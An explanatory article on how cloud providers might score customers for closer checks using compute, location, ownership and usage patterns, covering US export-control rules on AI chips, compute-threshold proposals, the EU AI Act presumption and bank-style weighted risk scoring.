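# Scoring cloud customers by compute, location, ownership and workload

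## What cloud customer risk scoring is meant to detect

Cloud customer risk scoring is a way for companies that rent out computing power to decide which customers need closer checks. A provider gathers facts about each customer, such as how much computing power it uses, where it operates and who owns it, and sorts customers by what those facts suggest. Banks have long done something similar to find money launderers. Cloud providers now face the same task because of AI chips, the specialized processors that train and run large AI models. US export law keeps the best of these chips from some buyers, but a company that cannot import a chip may still be able to rent one by the hour in another country.

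The simplest test measures only compute, the amount of computing power a customer uses. A provider could also weigh location, ownership, state ties, chip type and pattern of use, but whether it should depends largely on whom it hopes to find. People who debate this often have different culprits in mind.

### Renting machines to strangers

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) means renting servers, chips and storage remotely. Customers run their own software, so a rented server, unlike an online spreadsheet, can be used to host a shop, send phishing emails or train a language model.

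Cloud rental makes the real user of a chip hard to identify. When a data center buys ten thousand chips, the seller and the export authorities can examine one buyer. The data center may then rent those chips to hundreds of customers, some of them for an afternoon, and some of those customers resell what they rent. US licensing policy already tries to cover these end users. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, allows case-by-case review of sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. In return, the exporter must list remote users who are in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) has its headquarters there. The chip buyer must also screen out remote users whom the export rules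 bar.

This kind of screening is called know your customer (KYC), a banking term for identifying a customer, verifying the identity and keeping records of it. Ordinary due diligence applies the same modest checks to everybody. Enhanced due diligence adds closer checks for customers who seem to carry higher risk. A provider might ask them who the owners are and what the project is for, require documents to support the answers, and then monitor the account more closely. These closer checks take staff time and delay the customer, so a provider with many accounts cannot run them on every one and needs a test to select the few that should get them.

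### What US law has asked of providers

For years US export law required cloud providers to find out almost nothing about their customers. This position dates from an advisory opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered five questions about "grid" and "cloud" computing. According to the letter that prompted the opinion, the company offering such a service could not see what application a customer ran. The agency reasoned that a provider of computing capacity ships no goods and transmits no software or technology to the user, so the service falls outside the export regulations. If the customer sends its results abroad, the customer gets the benefit, and the provider does not become the exporter. The provider also did not have to ask about anyone's nationality.

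A provider still needed a license if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Knowledge included awareness of a high probability that it would, but the opinion created no general duty to find out. Treasury sanctions could also bar service to particular destinations or persons.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) reaffirmed the earlier view for online storefronts whose users run software in the cloud without downloading it, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That view remained unchanged until November 2026, when the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed it without overturning it.

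A separate line of policy began as a response to hackers, with a January 2021 executive order telling the Commerce Department to make providers verify their foreign customers. The department's draft rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would require every US provider of IaaS to write and follow a customer identification program and make its foreign resellers do the same. Providers would collect customers' names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses from which they used their accounts. Commenters had told the department that providers did not all collect the same data, though they normally collected an email address and a payment method.

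The provider would use this information to work out whether the customer and its beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner is a person who ultimately owns or controls a customer, whatever name is on the account; the draft counted anyone with at least 25 percent of the ownership interests. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the duties would end there. The provider would have to verify a foreign customer's identity, through documents or other means, well enough to form a reasonable belief that it knew who the customer was. It would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

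The draft called these procedures "risk-based" in the narrow sense that each provider was to assess the risks of its services, account-opening methods, available identifying information and customer base, and design checks to suit them. The closest equivalent to enhanced due diligence was a further check of an entity's signatories and owners, which applied only where the provider could not verify the customer's identity or had come to doubt it. A well-documented company renting ten thousand chips would not have triggered this check.

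The draft might have covered such a company through a separate reporting duty, which came from an October 2023 executive order on AI. Providers would have to tell the department about any transaction they knew of that could let a foreign person train a large AI model with capabilities useful in cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and disclose the training run. The department would set the technical conditions later, perhaps including a compute threshold. In a February 2024 client alert, the law firm WSGR warned that the definition might cover any sufficiently large model, in which case providers could have to report nearly every foreign party training one.

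The department took comments until April 29, 2024, and had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025. The training reports and reseller duties were based on that order. The customer identification program is based on a 2021 order that Trump signed in the last days of his first term, which the revocation did not affect. The program's current status is unclear, so it is safest to read the proposal as a design for customer checks rather than as law in force.

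### Three targets

Export controllers worry about who the customer is, because restricted parties could rent chips they are not allowed to buy. A company whose ultimate parent is in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, needs a license to obtain advanced chips wherever it operates. If it can rent the same chips in a third country, the control on shipments loses much of its purpose. An otherwise identical customer with a parent in Canada does not raise this concern.

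People who worry about dangerous models consider a much wider group of customers, since anyone with enough chips can train one, whether a domestic start-up or a foreign ministry. Their concern is what the customer makes, such as a model that finds software vulnerabilities or automates attacks. The 2024 draft fitted this concern badly because its training reports covered only foreign persons, so a US company training the same model would have gone unreported. Measuring compute helps to find large training runs, but it cannot by itself distinguish a harmful model from a harmless one of the same size.

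Risk scoring is also meant to detect criminals and spies who rent servers for attacks, the people the 2021 order was about. The Bureau of Industry and Security described foreign actors who had used rented US servers to steal data and target critical infrastructure, then moved quickly to replacement servers. A server that hosts a phishing page needs very little computing power and no AI chip, so the draft also covered free trial accounts, which any sensible compute threshold would exclude. It also listed red flags that should make a supplier inquire further before proceeding, such as suspicious identity documents and anomalous account activity. Even so, some commenters thought that capable attackers would get around identity checks.

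A signal's value therefore depends on the target. The ratings below are judgments of how useful each signal could plausibly be if a provider managed to establish it.

| Signal | Restricted party | Developer of a dangerous model | Attacker renting servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of compute | Useful for setting aside trivial rentals | Strong | Very weak |
| Location and ownership | Decisive | Weak | Some value, but easy to fake |
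| State ties | Strong | Some value, for likely purpose | Some value, for espionage |
| Chip type | Strong, because controls cover particular chips | Useful | Very weak |
| Pattern of use | Limited | Strong | Strong |
| Odd identity or payment details | Useful for spotting front companies | Weak | Strong |

One customer can belong in more than one column. For example, a restricted company might rent chips to train a model for use in attacks. But a provider that designs its test around that customer will miss both the hacker on a free trial and the domestic start-up. A claim that a test works therefore means little unless its author states what the test is meant to detect.

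### Measuring compute

US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). The formula belongs to the technical notes for entry 3A090 on the control list, the entry for advanced chips that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions, where each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a factor of 2 because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately, so in practice the score is the datasheet's peak speed in teraflops (trillions of operations per second) times the number of bits in each number. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

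Weighting by bit length keeps a chip from getting a higher rating because it processes shorter numbers faster. AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC* lists the MI325X chip's peak as 1,307.4 teraflops at 16 bits and 2,614.9 at 8 bits. Multiplying either figure by its bit length gives a TPP of about 20,900, just under the 21,000 ceiling in the January 2026 licensing rule.

Nvidia's H100, for years the standard chip for training large models, peaks at 989.4 teraflops at 16 bits, as does the H200, which has the same processor and more memory. Each chip's TPP is therefore 989.4 × 16, or about 15,830. Under the export regulations, as CustomsMobile reproduces them, exporters find the aggregate by summing the TPP of each chip. The November 2026 rule draws a line at 12,000,000 TPP. Dividing by 15,830 gives about 758 chips, so the 759th H100 crosses the line. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial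 Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, on an earlier rule that the government has since rescinded, equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which is a similar 15,800 each.

TPP measures capacity, the rate at which chips could work, rather than how much work a customer has done with them. The difference is like that between kilowatts and kilowatt-hours. At peak speed, 758 H100s running for 30 days perform about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, the same number as 7,580 H100s running for three days. A threshold on capacity would count the second customer as ten times larger than the first, even though both would count equally under a threshold on operations consumed. Providers cannot infer consumption from the size of a rental, because real workloads run below peak speed, sometimes far below it, and customers may leave rented chips idle. Total operations matter more than capacity for detecting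 dangerous models, because training a larger model on more data takes more operations however the customer spreads them over time.

### Tiers, scores and combined rules

A compute tier groups customers only by how much compute they use or can access. For example, a provider might apply enhanced due diligence to every customer above 12,000,000 TPP, whether it is a cancer institute or a shell company.

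A risk score is a number or grade that a provider gives a customer by weighing several signals. In the simplest version, each signal *x* has a weight *w*, the score is *w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ*, and the provider flags any customer whose score reaches a set threshold. Signals can offset each other, so a long record of ordinary business might carry a negative weight and cancel out a worrying address.

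A combined rule is a fixed legal test that applies only when several stated conditions all hold. The conditions aren't weighed against each other, so the rule doesn't cover a customer who meets all but one.

The way signals are combined affects which customers are flagged. Take three yes-or-no signals: the customer has more than 12,000,000 TPP, its ultimate parent is in Country Group D:5, and its usage looks like the training of a large model. A combined rule requires all three, while a much broader any-one test would flag a customer for any of them. A score might give compute 3 points, the parent 2 and the usage pattern 1, and flag customers at 4 or more. The cancer institute with a big cluster and neither of the other signals scores 3, so only the any-one test flags it. A retailer with a Chinese parent and a thousand H100s that run its online shop scores 5, so the score flags it but the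 combined rule does not.

When signals are yes-or-no, a score is equivalent to a logical rule. The one above amounts to "large compute, and either a D:5 parent or a training pattern". If every signal earned one point instead, a threshold of 3 would reproduce the combined rule and a threshold of 1 would reproduce the any-one test. A score differs from such rules when signals have degrees. If each 4,000,000 TPP earns a point, a customer with 16,000,000 TPP scores 4 on compute alone, whereas compute alone could never satisfy a rule that requires all three conditions.

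Precision is the share of flagged customers who are of concern, and recall is the share of customers of concern who get flagged. Adding a condition to a combined rule can only shrink the flagged group, so recall can never rise. Precision rises only if, within that group, the new condition is more common among customers of concern than among the others. The designs also respond differently when a fact is missing. Suppose a restricted company with a large cluster and an obvious training run hides its Chinese parent. The combined rule no longer flags the company, but the any-one test still does. Its score drops from 6 to 4, which is just enough to flag it but would not be if the provider had set the threshold at 5.

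## The case for tiers based on compute alone

Much of the appeal of sorting customers by compute is that a company can't easily hide how many chips it rents, because the provider counts the hours to bill for them. Ownership is easier to hide, since a company can put a subsidiary in a third country between itself and its parent. The best-known plan for sorting by compute is in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). Egan and Heim worried about Chinese companies renting restricted chips as well as about dangerous models, and thought one threshold could help with both.

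### Egan and Heim's scheme

The threshold would be a total number of operations, initially set near the number used to train GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time. Egan and Heim put the cost of that training run at about $50 million, so only a handful of models would have met the threshold in 2023. Government and industry would review it regularly.

Each provider would track its customers' chip-hours, as it already does for billing, and convert them into operations. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. They expect few customers to reach it unexpectedly, since nobody rents thousands of scarce chips without first negotiating with a sales team.

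Above the threshold, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, a registered address and the names of directors, board members and senior managers. Key personnel and beneficial owners would have to give their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identification numbers. The provider would check this information against official registries, ask what the compute was for and, where relevant, look into anyone the customer sublet it to. It would then watch for changes in usage and keep records of the compute it supplied or refused.

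The reporting step already depends on more than compute volume. The government would define "high-risk" profiles, and providers would report the customers who fitted them. A profile could include being on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license for controlled goods. It could also include funding from an unclear source, a compute order far larger than current leading models require, or strong links to a country of concern. Evidence of those links might be an owner's location, a manager's post at a research institution in that country, IP addresses or large flows of data. Egan and Heim leave the government to decide how these factors combine, so a profile could be a score, a combined rule or a plain list.

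The provider therefore uses compute to decide which customers to check thoroughly, and the other signals to help decide which to report. A Chinese-owned company below the threshold would be neither checked thoroughly nor reported, which Egan and Heim accept. They think a Chinese company's use of a few advanced chips is not a strategic threat, and a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, which nobody can do with an exported one. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers and proposed a license requirement only for companies on the Entity List that wanted compute above the threshold. For everyone else they suggested light identity checks under the 2021 executive order on hackers, so the scheme has two tiers.

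*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that checks based on compute would affect few customers. Providers serve everyone from individuals to government agencies, but only a few large companies can afford to build frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the best in existence. Providers can therefore limit thorough checks to these companies and leave everyone else alone. This also raises fewer privacy concerns, because the customers at this scale are companies, and data protection law guards individuals far more strictly. Heim and colleagues also wanted the checks to cover domestic customers, whom the 2023 executive order had left out. They note, however, that providers can add other criteria to a screen based on compute.

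### The argument, premise by premise

Put as strongly as possible, the case for compute alone runs like this:

1. Providers already measure how much compute each customer uses.
2. Training a dangerous model takes a very large amount of compute.
3. Few customers use that much, so providers can check all of them thoroughly.
4. A number treats every customer alike.
5. A bright line leaves providers little discretion.
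6. A dangerous model can come from a customer in any country.
7. Therefore providers should select customers for enhanced due diligence by compute and nothing else.

The conclusion is stronger than anything Egan and Heim wrote, and it does not quite follow. Even if compute is an excellent signal, a second signal could improve on it. The argument also needs the premise that the error, effort or unfairness introduced by other signals outweighs their benefit. Still, the premises are worth testing, because if most of them hold, anyone who proposes a more elaborate design has to show what the added complexity achieves.

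### What the provider's meter shows

Providers know their customers' chip-hours, but they have to assume a chip speed to convert those into operations. An H100 at its 16-bit peak performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so reaching 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, takes about 2.8 million chip-hours. Real workloads run slower, so a provider that assumes the 16-bit peak will seldom undercount, though 8-bit work can run about twice as fast.

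A running total also needs limits on what it counts and for how long. Egan and Heim write of projects that cross the threshold, whereas a bill covers an account. If the provider assumes peak speed and never resets the count, the retailer with a thousand H100s behind its online shop passes 10²⁵ operations in about four months without training anything. Any steady customer would eventually cross the threshold. Resetting the count annually would fix this but would miss a developer who trains slowly across the reset. The total can mislead even for a real developer, since Egan and Heim estimate that trial runs can bring total use to between two and four times the compute of the final training.

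Egan and Heim expected developers to try to evade compute thresholds by splitting large projects across several accounts or providers. Some US bank customers did the same with their deposits when banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. Training runs are awkward to split because they work best on one large cluster with fast connections between the chips, but a company can still run successive stages under different names. Egan and Heim wanted providers to compare customer information, perhaps by private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two firms find the customers they share without revealing the rest. Antitrust law might restrict such cooperation between competitors.

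All this weakens the case for scoring customers by compute alone. To add up a customer's compute, a provider has to know which accounts belong to that customer, and if the customer is determined to hide this, the provider has to investigate ownership. Metering is reliable for each account but much less reliable for a company's total across several accounts.

### Whether a dangerous model still needs a large cluster

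*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as a measure of risk, while calling it a "very crude proxy". More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, its error on the data it learns to predict. Lower loss tends to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean greater risk. Each of these correlations is imperfect, which weakens the link between compute and risk. A major strength of the measure is that a developer who uses less compute to score lower, with the same methods, gets a worse model.

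But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 taxonomy, treats algorithmic progress as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules, because a given capability takes less compute each year. It cites researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that a model can gain an ability this way without repeating the training run that first produced it.

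Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further, takes even less compute, usually around 1 percent of the original run according to Heim and Koessler. They cite estimates that fine-tuning and other later improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Suppose somebody downloads a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train and uses 1 percent of that compute to adapt it for cyberattacks. This would take about 28,000 H100-hours at peak speed, too little for any sensible compute tier to single out that customer, and would cost roughly $50,000 at the rental price of $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler assume.

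A developer can also use compute when the model runs, a stage called inference, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could let a model trained below a compute threshold match models above it, and so "break this entire approach". In a hypothetical example from *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴, a hundredth as many, in one that uses heavy inference.

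These criticisms concern thresholds for training a single model, and they apply only partly to cloud customers. A provider bills for inference as well as training, so if a customer rents ten thousand chips to give a modest model more compute per answer, the provider's records include all of them. A tier based on total use therefore counts inference that the training thresholds in AI laws miss, although it doesn't count inference on the customer's own machines. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes another gap. Several parties can run the same AI agent without knowing of each other, and one agent can store results for another to use later, so the compute behind a capability may not all appear on one account.

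The inference argument has limits too. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* concedes that a GPT-4-level model might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute, because gains level off until researchers find ways past the plateau. *Beyond Training* still considers training thresholds a useful pre-screen. A very large run still seems to be good evidence that a customer is building something powerful, but a small rental seems to be much weaker evidence than it was in 2023 that the customer is not.

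### Large customers who pose no concern

Egan and Heim expected most customers to use far less compute than the threshold and a few to use far more. Few would be near the threshold, so its exact position would hardly matter. They based this forecast on the fact that frontier training costs vastly more than ordinary AI work and few companies can pay for it.

Judging by the number of models, the upper cluster has since become more crowded. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler counted one model available in the EU that had officially passed 10²⁵ operations, and outside estimates added perhaps a handful more. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass the same threshold within months. One company can own several of those models, so the number of customers grows more slowly. But Heim and Koessler cite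 a finding that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years, which brings smaller companies over any fixed threshold.

Large customers are also less likely than before to be training anything. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a report of about four units of compute going to inference for each unit going to training, and expects the balance to tip further. A provider that checks every large customer will check many companies that only run a chatbot or recommend products, and the cancer institute along with them. (How many of those flagged turn out to be of concern is a separate question about error rates.)

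Identity checks are perhaps only a small burden on harmless customers. A company about to spend $50 million on chips can easily produce its incorporation papers, and its bank has probably asked for them already. The burden also falls mostly on customers who can afford it. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million, and for one of 10²⁶ about $70 million. Harmless customers suffer serious harm only if the provider delays or refuses service merely because they are large, or if the threshold drops so low that small laboratories have to hire compliance staff.

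### One number for everybody

Under a compute tier, two customers with the same usage get the same checks, whatever their owners' nationality. The provider also doesn't have to judge whether a foreign university looks suspicious. Supporters of a global pause in AI development value this objectivity too. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue that a limit on compute works even against dangers that nobody has thought to test for, which tests for dangerous capabilities miss.

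Someone must still use discretion to set the compute threshold. They have reason to lower it if training becomes more efficient, because a given capability then takes fewer operations, or if the number of capable attackers grows. They have reason to raise it if chips get cheaper, because the rule would otherwise reach ever smaller companies, or if evidence shows that models above the threshold are harmless. Heim and Koessler list all these considerations, but no formula determines how to weigh them. With a fixed threshold, one public body makes the judgment once, in the open, instead of every provider making it privately for each customer. That is a real gain, though publishing the number also lets evaders know exactly what to stay under.

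The premise about nationality is true, and it gives a provider looking for dangerous models good reason to begin with compute. But it doesn't make ownership irrelevant to export controls, which depend on a company's ultimate parent.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds have a good reply to much of this, which is that regulators only need compute to decide who gets a closer look. Heim and Koessler call it an "initial filter". They propose that stricter requirements should rest on better measures. A crude measure that is easy to apply may trigger notification or a risk assessment, while burdensome and final requirements should wait for better evidence, such as tests of what the model can do. Other fields use similar filters. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks it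 creates, even though the user count doesn't prove that the platform is harmful.

Under this principle, a cloud provider could demand documents from a customer because of its size, but could not turn the customer away for that reason alone. This answers most complaints about harmless large customers, since the review is meant to clear them.

If later stages review only the customers that a compute tier flags, and the tier misses three in ten customers of concern, those stages cannot raise recall above 70 percent. Heim and Koessler suggest a safety margin of about a factor of ten to allow for future improvements to trained models, and they leave risky low-compute models partly to other laws. Egan and Heim likewise rely on other safeguards for smaller models that could help with chemical weapons or hacking. Those choices are reasonable for people worried about frontier models, but they would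 not satisfy an official looking for restricted companies or for hackers using free trials.

The second stage also differs in the cloud, because a regulator can have a model tested but a cloud provider usually has no access to its customer's model. The provider has to rely on the customer's identity, owners, stated purpose and pattern of use, which are the same signals that a risk score would weigh. Both camps would therefore look at ownership eventually, but they disagree over whether a worrying owner can bring a customer under review when its compute is modest.

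### The EU's presumption and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act applies a compute threshold to models instead of customers, and other evidence can correct the result in either direction. The Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market. A model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes it has them once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* (text current to July 27, 2026).

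A developer can contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities, but the developer bears the burden of proof, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of official guidelines. The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *Annex XIII* lists the criteria the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the quality or size of the training data, the kinds of input and output, and the number of users. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment" of these criteria. This second route therefore resembles a risk score without published weights, and it is meant to cover models that the compute threshold misses.

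The number has still attracted most of the criticism. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects that one-dimensional compute thresholds depart from the Act's original principle of technological neutrality. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, accept the threshold but propose regular reviews with expert groups to keep it current. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed a threshold review as a priority for 2026 and the systemic-risk criteria as a matter to set aside. In April Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments. The figure is still 10²⁵ in the July text.

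A cloud regulator could borrow the design by presuming that large customers need enhanced due diligence, letting them show otherwise, and keeping a way to bring in smaller ones. But it would have to choose those smaller customers using facts about the customers themselves. The original criteria describe a model and its reach, and a provider that rents out bare machines normally sees neither the parameters nor the training data.

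## The case for weighted scores that use several signals

The amount of compute a customer rents limits how much harm it could do, whether by training a dangerous model or by giving a restricted company the use of chips it cannot buy. Ownership, location, history and pattern of use are better guides than compute to whether the customer will do such harm. Providers have limited time for enhanced due diligence and should spend it where possible harm and likelihood are jointly highest, so they need a score that combines these signals.

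Suppose one customer rents 10,000 chips and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being of concern. Another rents 1,000 chips and has a 1 in 100 chance. If possible harm grows in proportion to the number of chips, the expected harm is 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1 for the first customer and 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 for the second. A provider with time for one check should check the smaller customer, but under compute tiers it would check the larger one.

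This reasoning helps only if the provider can tell the two customers apart, and nobody observes those probabilities directly. A score is an estimate of them based on facts the provider can collect. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes a proposal, borrowed from banking, for cloud providers to keep a risk profile of every customer and tell the government about suspicious activity, such as a developer that seems to use much more compute than its stated project needs.

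### How banks rate their customers

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard against money laundering. It adopted the current recommendations in February 2012 and last amended them in June 2026 (FATF, 2012). They follow a "risk-based approach", under which countries and banks identify their risks, then apply stronger measures where risk is high and lighter ones where it is low. FATF's *Risk-Based Approach for the Banking Sector* (2014) treats this approach as central to making the whole standard effective.

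FATF strengthened its provisions on lighter measures in February 2025 because about 1.4 billion people still had no bank account. FATF (2025) replaced the word "commensurate" with "proportionate", and defined a proportionate measure as one that fits the level of identified risk and effectively reduces it. Countries must now allow and encourage simplified checks where the risk is lower. Supervisors must take account of what a bank already does to reduce risk, so that the bank does not overcomply because it only partly understands the risk. If a cloud provider copied only the stronger measures, its score would add customers to the list for closer checks and never remove any.

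Banks usually sort the facts about a customer under four headings: customer, geography, product and channel. Customer covers who the customer is and who owns it, and geography covers where it has its headquarters and does business. Product is what the customer buys, and channel is how it reached the bank, such as in person or through an intermediary. All four have counterparts in the cloud, where, for example, a cluster of AI chips is a riskier product than a web server and a reseller is a riskier channel than a direct contract. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, also lists transactions, which correspond to the pattern of use in the cloud.

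Banks commonly turn these facts into a rating of low, medium or high. According to the Wolfsberg Group, the rating can guide how much due diligence a customer gets, who must approve the relationship, how often the bank reviews it and how closely the bank monitors the account. A cloud provider could likewise review a medium-risk customer once a year without demanding its ownership records, whereas a yes-or-no test would let the provider treat customers in only two ways.

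The EU leaves much of the detail to the banks. The European Banking Authority's 2021 guidelines list risk factors and examples of simplified and enhanced checks, but neither list is exhaustive. Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, adopted the guidelines by circular that September. They do not require banks to drop whole categories of customers regardless of each customer's risk. By the same logic, a cloud provider would look more closely at customers with a Chinese parent company but would not turn them all away.

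Software often calculates weighted scores. Oracle's *B.2.2 Risk Calculation for Customer E*, from the manual for a product it sells to banks, shows how to score an imaginary telecommunications company headquartered in the United States with operations in Romania. Each factor has a risk value, between 0 and 100 in this example, and a weight, and the weights add up to 100 percent. The headquarters has a value of 90 and a weight of 7.5 percent, so it contributes 6.75 points. Romania has a value of 100 and the same weight, so it contributes 7.5 points. The industry also contributes 7.5 points, with a value of 50 and a weight of 15 percent. The remaining factors bring the total to 46.25, which is a medium rating.

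The software still escalates Customer E for review because the company appears on a list of politically exposed persons (people in prominent public positions and those close to them), and its watch-list value of 40 exceeds a separate limit. That match added only 8 points to the total. A weighted sum can dilute a fact that should be enough by itself to trigger a review, and the usual remedy is an override like this one.

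The example also shows how weights go out of date. Customer E opened one account online, which has a risk value of 70, and another in a branch, which has a value of 20. But since the 2025 revision, FATF has listed remote dealings as potentially higher risk only where the bank has not taken suitable steps to reduce that risk, because remote business has become normal in many countries. Nearly all cloud customers sign up remotely, so copying this factor would raise almost every customer's score and do little to tell them apart.

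A more serious limit of the comparison with banks is that banks do not weigh several signals when the law forbids business with a company on a sanctions list, even if that company has been a blameless customer for years. Export controls on chips are similar, since a license requirement can depend entirely on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. The banking model is better suited to finding dangerous developers and hackers, because no list names them in advance.

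### The official warning signs for AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is the closest thing to an official set of signals for AI chips. BIS issued it on May 13, 2025, the day it announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Framework, the previous administration's plan for controlling chip exports worldwide. The guidance is for companies that sell and ship chips, so cloud providers appear in it mainly as buyers to watch. Most of its 11 red flags have a counterpart for a provider examining its own customers.

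| Subject | Red flags for a chip seller | Counterpart for a cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase history | The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when US controls began; or it did, and received significantly more afterwards | A customer with no history of large rentals, or with a sudden increase |
| Address and identity | A home address is the only location given, for more chips than personal use would explain; the company has little or no online presence, or its English and other websites differ suspiciously; it shares an address, or nearly does, with a party on a US screening list; the end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | Much the same |
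| Location and ownership | The delivery address is unknown, or the seller cannot establish whether the headquarters or ultimate parent is in Country Group D:5 or Macau; the purchaser's address is in a country where advanced chips need a license | Much the same, except that nobody delivers anything |
| Line of business | The recipient, such as a freight forwarder or mail center, is not in a business that needs many advanced chips | A freight company that rents a training cluster |
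| Data centers | The data center cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling or space to run the chips; a customer that rents out computing cannot confirm that its users do not have their headquarters in China | None for the first, since the provider runs the chips itself; for the second, a reseller that cannot vouch for its users |

BIS gives no weights, points or cut-off, and it describes the list as non-exhaustive. Suppliers still have to weigh the flags themselves, whether or not they write the weights down. The two flags about purchase history cover every company that began buying advanced chips after October 2022 and every earlier buyer whose purchases then rose significantly. After several years of rapid growth in AI, that is probably most of the market, so a test that flagged a customer for any one of the 11 would flag nearly everybody. The flags also differ in seriousness, since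 an address shared with a sanctioned company is plainly worse than a first purchase in 2023.

The guidance also sets out seven due diligence actions for new customers and for companies that rent out computing, especially those outside Country Group A:1, which consists mostly of US allies. For three of them, the supplier collects facts about the customer: when it was incorporated, whether it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, and whether its business fits the order. Another three involve written warnings and assurances. The supplier tells customers that the chips are subject to export rules, obtains a certificate naming the parties and the intended use, and gets a written statement from the data center that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers. BIS recommends confirming such statements through site visits or independent auditors.

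Under the seventh action, suppliers should find out whether a data center has the infrastructure to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. BIS considers that sites this large merit extra scrutiny because they could give companies from countries of concern enough chips to train AI models. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling roughly double that, so 10 megawatts can run about 7,000 of them. This is around nine times the 759 chips that cross the 12,000,000 TPP line. Even for sites this large, BIS combines the power threshold with questions about ownership and use.

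Suppliers have legal reasons to take the signals seriously. Under BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which came out the same day, a supplier may need a license if it knows that a cloud provider will use the chips to train a model for a party headquartered in D:5 or Macau and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The requirement can also apply to a US person whose services support the training. Awareness of a high probability again counts as knowledge, and suppliers may not "self-blind" by declining to look.

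Gibson Dunn's *BIS Initiates Rescission of AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's client alert, calls the guidance and its companion documents "regulatory in effect". Another firm, Hughes Hubbard (2025), describes decisions about how much diligence to do as "inherently subjective judgments". A published score would at least make those judgments explicit, which is a good argument for having one, but BIS has supplied only the signals that could go into it.

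### Choosing the factors, weights and cut-off

The factors in a score sometimes need to be combinations of facts rather than single facts. In BlueDot Impact's example, a developer has too much compute for its project. Neither the large rental nor the modest project is suspicious alone. Several of the BIS flags work the same way, such as a home address that matters only when the order is too large for personal use. A weighted sum of the separate facts misses the mismatch because it adds the same points for a large rental whatever the project, so the scorer has to include the mismatch as a separate factor.

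Weights come next. Expected harm is a product, possible harm times likelihood, so it may seem odd to add points together. Logarithms connect the two:

log(harm × likelihood) = log(harm) + log(likelihood)

With base-10 logarithms, the customer with 10,000 chips and a 1 in 10,000 chance scores 4 − 4 = 0. The one with 1,000 chips and a 1 in 100 chance scores 3 − 2 = 1, so it still ranks higher. Each tenfold increase in compute adds one point. If every extra thousand chips added a point instead, size would outweigh everything else in the score.

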